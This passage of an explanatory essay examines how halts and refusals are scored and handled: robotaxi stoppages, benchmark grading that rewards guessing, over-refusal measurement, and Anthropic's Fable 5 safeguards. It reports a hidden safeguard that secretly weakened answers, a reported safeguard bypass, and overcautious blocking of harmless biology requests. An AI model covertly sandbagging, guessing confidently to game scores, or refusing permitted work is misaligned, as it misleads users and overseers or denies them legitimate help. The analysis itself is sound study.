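The way Cruise reported the crash shows more about how people view halts. According to Fortune, its early communications told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and left out that it had dragged her. Regulators would find the stop reassuring. Cruise's summary of the Quinn Emanuel review says the evidence did not establish that Cruise staff meant to mislead anyone in their 3 October briefings. In those briefings they played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the whole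 event. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents.

Cruise kept its robotaxis running through months of complaints about blocked streets, but they all came off the road once it was known that one had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that General Motors shut down Cruise's robotaxi operations and that the Justice Department opened an investigation.

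### Waymo's stoppages in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, sometimes in the middle of busy junctions.

Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. So many cars did this at once that the requests backed up, and the cars stood still while they waited for an answer. Most of these stops were probably false halts, in the sense used for the payment company, since other Waymo cars were getting through dark junctions all over the city. The two totals don't give a rate, though, because the traffic jam could have stopped some cars, rather than a signal.

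A false halt does more harm when there is a backlog. In the payment example, each one cost the same $20 however many there were. But when a small group of reviewers handles all the halts, each new halt also delays the others. Suppose 20 remote workers each take half a minute to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. The cars hardly wait if 30 requests arrive each minute, but if 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 15 minutes. A check that causes almost no delay on an ordinary day can therefore block a city when many cars need it at once.

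The Waymo case matches several steps of the sequence. The stops drew immediate complaints, somebody counted them, and they were the subject of a hearing in March 2026. Within days of the blackout, Waymo said that the confirmation requests dated from its cautious early period and that it would adapt them to its present size. It also announced a software change that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

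This may be a good repair. A car with data showing that the whole district has lost power can better identify why a signal is dark, so it can avoid unnecessary stops and still make the necessary ones. But if the change only makes cars send fewer requests, some of the missing requests will be ones a remote worker would have refused. Either effect would reduce the number of stopped cars, so readers can't tell from that number which has happened. To show that, Waymo would have to publish how its cars behave at dark junctions, including collisions and near misses, before and after the change. It could also have hired more remote workers or had waiting cars pull over, which would have reduced the harm from each stop without reducing the number of stops.

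People who wanted fewer stops had a serious argument, because stopped robotaxis have blocked emergency vehicles. San Francisco's fire department was already complaining about this in 2023. A car that blocks a fire engine can harm people down the street, and it may do more harm than a slightly risky turn would have. Such harm can also be as hard to trace as a wrong payment, since nobody can be sure whether a patient died because an ambulance arrived four minutes late.

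Driverless cars differ from the Therac-25 in what happens after they stop. When the radiation beam stops, the patient misses a few minutes of treatment and can have it later. A stopped car is still on the road, and whether that is safe depends on where it is and who is behind it. A rule that a car should stop whenever it is unclear whether moving is safe would have helped the woman under the Cruise robotaxi, but it would have worsened the disruption during the blackout.

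### Waymo and the school buses

In the same months, Waymo's cars also failed to stop when they should have, repeatedly driving past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. American drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing.

Passengers had no reason to complain, since passing the bus got them there sooner. The violations became known through other people's cameras. In Atlanta, somebody filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in September 2025, and the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October. In Austin, Texas, the school district had cameras on its buses to catch human drivers. By late November it had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August. Waymo recalled its software in December.

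About four months passed between the first Austin violation and the recall, whereas the San Francisco stoppages were public knowledge within the hour and Waymo promised a remedy within days. Slow detection explains only part of the delay over the buses, because the Atlanta video had been public for more than two months by the time of the recall. The difference also depended on luck, because without the cameras on Austin's buses, most of the 19 violations would have left no trace outside Waymo's own recordings. There they would have looked like any other overtaking manoeuvre until somebody went looking for them.

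Once people knew about the violations, the response was firmer than it was to the stoppages. The violations led to a federal investigation and a recall, although no child had been hurt, while the stoppages led to a hearing. The recall was meant to make the cars stop more often, so the regulator was pushing in the opposite direction from the public in San Francisco. The Austin district kept reporting violations after Waymo first updated the software, and could do so only because its buses were still filming.

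## How AI tests score declining to answer

The cameras on Austin's school buses gave Waymo a reason to make its cars stop more often. Developers of language models get much of their feedback from benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that anyone can use to score a model. On most benchmarks, a model that says "I don't know" gets zero, the same as for a wrong answer, so its developers have no reason to teach it to decline to answer.

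### Why guessing is the best policy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a birthday. A model that has no information about someone's birthday can guess a date, with a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, or answer "I don't know" and score zero. Over 365 such questions, guessing scores about one point and produces about 364 false statements, which carry no penalty.

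The same holds for any question. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best choice on a test that marks answers only right or wrong, however unsure the model is. They think this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, so they may drop a change that prevents errors if it also lowers accuracy. The clerk who earned a bonus for processing payments but nothing for checking them was in a similar position.

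To find out how common this scoring was, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in June 2025 and at ten benchmarks that appeared on them.

| How the benchmark is graded | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Multiple choice or a matching answer | BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer in mathematics | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
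| Checks that the model followed instructions | IFEval | None |
| Software tests of a program repair | SWE-bench | None |
| A rubric from 1 to 10, applied by another model | WildBench | Partial |

Even partial credit may favour guessing. WildBench's rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which could describe "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Several other benchmarks use a model to grade answers, and model graders sometimes accept long, wrong answers.

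Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. HELM, a collection of hundreds of tests that supplied five of the ten, also includes questions on which "unknown" is the correct answer, though not on the leaderboard it features first. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, measures both models' accuracy and how well their stated confidence matches it. But a model that got every question wrong would score perfectly on the second measure if it reported 0% confidence in every answer.

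There is also a decent case for right-or-wrong scoring. Someone who wants to know whether a model can repair software has little use for an admission that it can't, and guesses on a test hurt nobody. The scoring becomes a problem when a developer uses the same score to choose the model that people will rely on for facts.

### A penalty stated in the question

Exam boards dealt with guessing long before language models existed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the 2026 paper, list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT among those that have taken off marks for wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. They propose something similar for AI. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers.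 The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint misprints it as 2.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.2 points on average, one that is 75% likely gains nothing, and one that is 60% likely loses 0.6. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. In the payment example, a wrong payment costs a hundred times as much as a delay, so the system should release a payment only if it is more than 99% likely to be good.

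An examiner can get the same effect as a three-point penalty for wrong answers by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns them into 1, 0 and −3.

Researchers have penalized wrong answers before, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty written into every question, because the right amount of caution depends on what is at stake. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. Without a stated penalty, the test's designer has to choose a level of caution that suits everyone, and developers are unlikely to agree on one.

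A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows the difference. A model is 95% sure of each of its answers to 60 questions and 60% sure of each of the other 40, and it is right at those rates.

| What the model does | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 81 | 24 |
| Always abstains when less than 75% sure | 57 | 48 |
| Reads the penalty and adjusts | 81 | 48 |

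The instruction makes it possible for one model to do best on both tests. Without it, neither fixed habit can do so, and developers who face mostly the first kind of test will train models to answer everything.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. OpenAI compared two of its small models on it in 2025, and Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison. They first asked the questions as written, then added an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

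| Run | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun, scoring not stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini in both ordinary runs, although it gives about three times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher. Its accuracy was lower in the ordinary runs because it declined to answer more often.

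The rerun also shows roughly how often GPT-5-mini was right to abstain. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly nine in ten of those abstentions were correct halts, compared with 15% of the halts in the payment system. Guessing added nearly ten wrong answers for each extra correct one, yet it would raise the model's score on a right-or-wrong test.

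GPT-5-mini was still far from cautious. In the 2025 run, fewer than half of the answers it gave were right, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored −4, and o4-mini would have scored −51. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0, higher than both.

Three of the four people who wrote the Nature paper work or have worked for OpenAI, which benefits if buyers judge its newer model by errors instead of accuracy. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and the code for the rerun is public.

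### Four larger models

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring method would discourage a developer from adopting a known way to reduce hallucinations. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The table shows scores out of 100 without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty, not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
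|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, but improves every model's results in the other three columns. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would probably reject the check.

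The second column shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the model doesn't know about the penalty. Telling the model how it will be scored helps mainly in the third column, where there is no penalty, but that comparison slightly overstates the benefit. Because abstaining is pointless there, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt asking the model to pick the better of the two answers. The gains of one or two points come from this different procedure, which a developer would have to switch on for tests of that kind. The check also needs three calls to the model for each question instead of one, and the scores don't account for the extra calls.

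The models also responded to the instructions without any new training. Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess, and GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 5 to 18 when the question mentioned the penalty. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold went up, but still not nearly enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

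### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. Because the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

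Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A program that always abstained would have scored zero, beating or tying the other 36. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 40, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to the model's accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate.

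Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. This is close to the missed-abstention rate of Wen and colleagues. In June the lowest rate it listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. OpenAI points out that a small model may find it easier to recognize its limits, since one that knows no Māori can safely decline every question in Māori. But a model can also lower its rate by declining more often, and one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

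Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, by contrast answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that its accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, but its hallucination rate rose by 14, to 50%. If Opus 4.8 had got 45% of the questions right, it would have got about 20% wrong, and Opus 5 would have got 52% right and 24% wrong. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, the net score would have risen from about 25 to 28. With three points deducted, it would have fallen from about −14 to −20. So even a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers can reward a model for giving more of them, if the penalty is lower than the harm they do.

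In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from its AA-Omniscience test, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a lower net score of 46.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | About 59% | 68% |
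| Wrong | About 5% | About 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | About 37% | About 10% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | About 45 | About 2 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy, somewhat lower on the net score and far lower with a penalty of 3. Someone who checks every answer might sensibly prefer Fable because it answers more questions correctly, but someone who can't check would get a false answer in about one of every four replies, compared with about one in 14 from Gemini.

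### Blocked requests in test scores

An evaluator has to decide how to score a test question that a safeguard blocks. Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biology also blocked some ordinary exam questions. Artificial Analysis tested the model with Anthropic's fallback switched on, so Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and those answers counted toward Fable 5's score. The fallback was used in about 8% of the tasks behind Artificial Analysis's main index, and in 9% of those in Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic had put the average at under 5% of users' sessions. Vals AI, another company that tests models, also published scores that counted refusals as zero.

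How blocked questions are scored can change a ranking. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 7 points ahead of the older Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the blocked questions as on the others, its answers supplied about 4 of those 53 points. Counting blocked questions as zero would then leave Fable 5 at about 49%, still ahead. But if Opus 4.8 got all of them right, Fable 5 would drop to 44% and fall behind Opus 4.8.

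A blended score is closer to what a customer gets with fallback switched on, and a score that counts refusals as zeros shows how much performance the customer would lose to the safeguards without it. Neither score includes credit for a correct refusal. Exams like these presumably contain very few questions that a model ought to refuse, so even a safeguard that stopped every dangerous request would add almost nothing to the score. On AA-Omniscience, a refusal would at least be scored no worse than an abstention, because the net score treats them alike.

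### How far scoring explains the guessing

Models make things up before anyone has scored them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and Kalai and colleagues show that this produces falsehoods even if the text contains none. They imagine using the model to sort statements, half of them valid and half random errors, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that

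error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − *V*/*E* − δ.

*V* and *E* are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If a person's birthday never appeared in that text, the model can separate the right date from the 364 wrong ones hardly better than a coin toss would, so nearly all the birthdays it produces for such people will be wrong. A related result applies to facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

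Scoring therefore can't be the original cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues make the narrower claim that later training could teach models to abstain and that accuracy scores work against this. Their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model is useless, but a test with a high penalty for wrong answers would still rank it above all four larger models in their experiment (without the check). Testing each model at several penalties would reveal this, because the model that always abstains would come last when the penalty was zero.

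Penalties also work only if a model can estimate, at least roughly, when it might be wrong. The preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The changing dates suggest uncertainty that a model could be trained to report, and the check for agreement would probably have caught them. But a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass that check and be penalized.

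The evidence is weakest on whether scoring changes behaviour. Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions and recalculated the scores, but they did not train a model on the new scoring. To show that scoring causes the guessing, researchers would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in the reward for abstaining, then compare them on ordinary questions with no stated penalty. Users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a model that behaves well on tests that state a confidence threshold might not behave as well with users.

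The evidence from developers' releases so far is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the model before it, so accuracy scores aren't the only thing that decides what developers release. Kalai and colleagues doubted that separate hallucination tests would attract enough attention to matter, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers one, AA-Omniscience, and Artificial Analysis was counting it towards its main index by June 2026. Google has since brought its hallucination rate down to 4% with Gemini 4 Argon, which might be a response to such tests. But Anthropic's Opus 5, released eight months after AA-Omniscience appeared, guessed more than the model it replaced.

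## How AI refusals come to be handled as product faults

A needless refusal annoys people immediately, unlike a wrong guess. When a model refuses a harmless request, the user can post the reply online for others to laugh at. Researchers and developers have turned such complaints into a measurement called over-refusal, the rate at which a model or its safeguards refuse harmless requests.

### From complaints to a measured rate

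A well-known early example was the question of how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones in this way, and 200 similar prompts that a model should refuse. Meta's Llama 2 flatly refused more than a third of the safe prompts. The researchers thought such models were reacting more to single words like "kill" than to the meaning of the sentence.

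*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 80,000 harmless prompts, which language models helped to write. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. If a model's over-refusal rate falls, it may therefore be better at telling harmless prompts from toxic ones, or it may simply refuse less.

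System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, often give both rates. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models of 2025 refused well under 1% of the harmless requests in its standard test. Such rates depend heavily on how innocent the test requests look. They can also leave out many of the blocked replies users see, because many products include classifiers, separate AI systems that check a conversation and can block the reply even when the model doesn't refuse.

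OpenAI changed what it counts as a good answer. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it introduced a training method described in its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Earlier training had taught models to sort requests into those to answer fully and those to refuse. This works badly for dual-use questions, which a student and an attacker might ask in the same words. The newer method judges the reply instead of the request. Each reply gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two. These invented scores are for a question about a hazardous chemical reaction:

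| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A bare refusal is perfectly safe but scores little higher than a dangerous answer, so training pushes the model towards a partial answer. A refusal that gave reasons and suggested a safe alternative would score higher than a bare one. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than its older o3 model on dual-use questions. However, a person who gets a partial answer may not realize that anything is missing.

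### Claude Fable 5's launch

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said the safeguards were stricter than it would have liked. According to the launch post, classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, and users saw a notice. This happened to most biology and chemistry requests.

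Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and a more precise classifier would have taken longer to build. It later described its approach as a safety margin. On a scale from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous requests, Anthropic set the cut-off some way into the harmless end, so that a dangerous request would have to look very innocent to get through. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also stops more harmless ones, and Fable 5's margin was much wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model.

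Users noticed the safeguards within days. By 12 June, many had complained that they were too broad, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) cited those complaints as evidence of the safeguards' strength. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Under another safeguard, disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card, the model would, without telling the user, deliberately weaken its answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers attacked the policy within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic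 apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible, with the same fallback to Opus 4.8 as the other safeguards.

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Its critics therefore got an openly declared safeguard, which may block more requests. They objected mainly to not being told, since so little traffic was affected that the number of refusals can hardly have been their main grievance.

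When a halt is hidden, users also don't know to complain if it was a mistake. A researcher who got a weakened answer might blame the model's ability or their own question, and nobody outside Anthropic could have checked whether the false positives really were few.

### What Anthropic's fallback rates measure

Anthropic's published figures on Fable 5's fallbacks are easy to confuse. Fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback at launch, which is the same finding as more than 95% having none. The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which announced an update on 7 August, and is the drop in biology fallbacks in the company's tests, not a share of sessions.

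Outsiders cannot work out the overall fallback rate after the update, because Anthropic has not published biology's share of fallbacks and had also changed the cybersecurity safeguards in July. If 50 of every 1,000 sessions had a fallback before the update, and biology accounted for 20 of them, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would leave 3, and the overall rate would fall from 5% to 3.3%. If biology accounted for 40, the rate would fall to 1.6%.

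The 5% covers every trigger, correct or mistaken, so it isn't a false-refusal rate either. But most of the people affected probably meant no harm. If one session in 1,000 were a real attempt at misuse and the safeguards caught it, the other 49 of the 50 fallbacks would affect harmless users. This could still be worthwhile if missing that attempt would do more harm than 49 needless fallbacks, as it probably would for a biological weapon but might not for a prank.

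An average over sessions also hides how much the rate varies between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a virologist might see one in nearly every session. The rate per request is also lower than the rate per session. If each session contained 20 requests and the fallbacks were spread evenly, a 5% session rate would mean the safeguards blocked roughly one request in 400.

### The export controls and the relaunch

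On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report that Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards.

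Anthropic argued that this was a minor failure. It found that several less capable public models could produce the same results, and it considered the request a borderline one that the safeguards blocked only out of caution. It also argued that no leading developer could release a new model if governments recalled products over a single narrow bypass.

The company had an obvious interest in this view, and the government's reasoning is hard to judge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published the order, and Anthropic said the letter it received gave no details of the concern. Officials may have worried more about what somebody else might obtain later than about what the researchers had obtained.

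The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

The August update loosened the biology safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now reach Fable 5 far more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

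Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but its announcement doesn't give miss rates for the old and new classifiers. As with Waymo's software change, outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from better judgement.

| Problem | How soon it became known | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weakening of answers | Within hours of the launch | An apology and a promise of visibility a day after the launch |
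| Harmless biology requests blocked | Anthropic expected it before the launch | A large reduction after 59 days |
| One safeguard bypassed | Within three days of the launch | Fable 5 unavailable for about 19 days, then stricter blocking |

Users complained about false refusals almost immediately, as one would expect if organizations notice halts more than wrong actions. But the most severe response came after the safeguards failed to block something they should have. People lost access to Fable 5 even if they had never had a request refused, and the fix made the model refuse more. A developer that had been through this would have good reason to keep its safeguards strict, however much users complained.

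This miss drew a harsh response, but it came to light because researchers looked for it and reported it. Most misses may still draw no response.

The government and Anthropic also lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a miss was. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find it. If governments adopted it, they might respond to a small failure without removing a whole product.

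### The costs of refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal can do harm, so developers would have reason to reduce it even if nobody complained. The harm is clearest in medicine and computer security, where useful and dangerous requests often look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

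Anthropic also tested how well its strongest models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. The models did better than specialized software, though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so the safeguards kept it from most of the researchers who could have used it. Even after the August update, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

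Security teams have to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. If a safeguard blocks their requests for help, a flaw may stay open longer. Nobody is likely to trace a later break-in to a blocked request, just as no patient will know that a drug arrived a year late because a chemist had to use a weaker model. Users notice the annoyance of a false refusal at once, but its most serious harms can be as hard to find as those of a wrong action. Complaints may therefore lead a developer to overestimate some harms and miss others.

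Refusals also affect some users more than others. An honest user will often accept the weaker answer, while a determined attacker has a reason to keep rephrasing the request or try another model. Anthropic offers verification programmes that loosen the safeguards for people who do legitimate work in security or the life sciences. These probably help a pharmaceutical company more than a student or hobbyist with no institution to vouch for them. On the product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a later version, Anthropic still warns that many cybersecurity and biology requests go to less capable models.

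Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the model should behave and rejects the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. It treats failing to help as a drawback that is sometimes justified, and over-caution as a risk just as real as doing harm. Five months later, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to its best public model, arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Blocked users still got an answer from Opus.

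How much the biologists lost depends on the comparison. They had a much worse tool than an unrestricted Fable 5. But Anthropic estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months, during which nobody, including the biologists, would have had Fable 5.

### The dispute over military use

The US Department of Defense believes that a refusal could cost lives. In 2026 it excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. Three months later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026), this time penalizing Anthropic for blocking too little. The government cited national security in both cases.

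The military had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on a court opinion. In January, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on 26 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk.

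Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon considered limits on these uses unnecessary because law or military policy already covered them. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, or that Anthropic might alter the model to restrict how the military used it.

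If the law already ruled out the uses that worried Anthropic, the contract terms would have constrained the Pentagon very little. They would still have mattered if the two sides disagreed about what the law allowed, because somebody would then have to decide, perhaps during a war. The terms themselves may not have been the main obstacle. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own defence contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the wording and enforcement of the two companies' limits may differ.

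Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them.

| | Title 10 procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
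| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she considered inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

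The appeals court in Washington concluded that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the designation. The majority deferred heavily to the government on national security. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the department can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work on department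 contracts.

### A supplier's refusal and a model's refusal

Anthropic's executives refused a contract term in advance, and the department could negotiate with them or buy from somebody else. When Claude refuses a request, nobody at Anthropic has considered that case, and the user may find out only in the middle of urgent work. The remedies also differ, since retraining can correct a model that misjudges harmless requests but can't settle whether a company may limit what its customers do with the model.

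It is also harder to judge whether a supplier was right to refuse than whether an invoice was forged, which an investigator can establish. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which uses would be wrong and who should decide, so no audit could settle their dispute.

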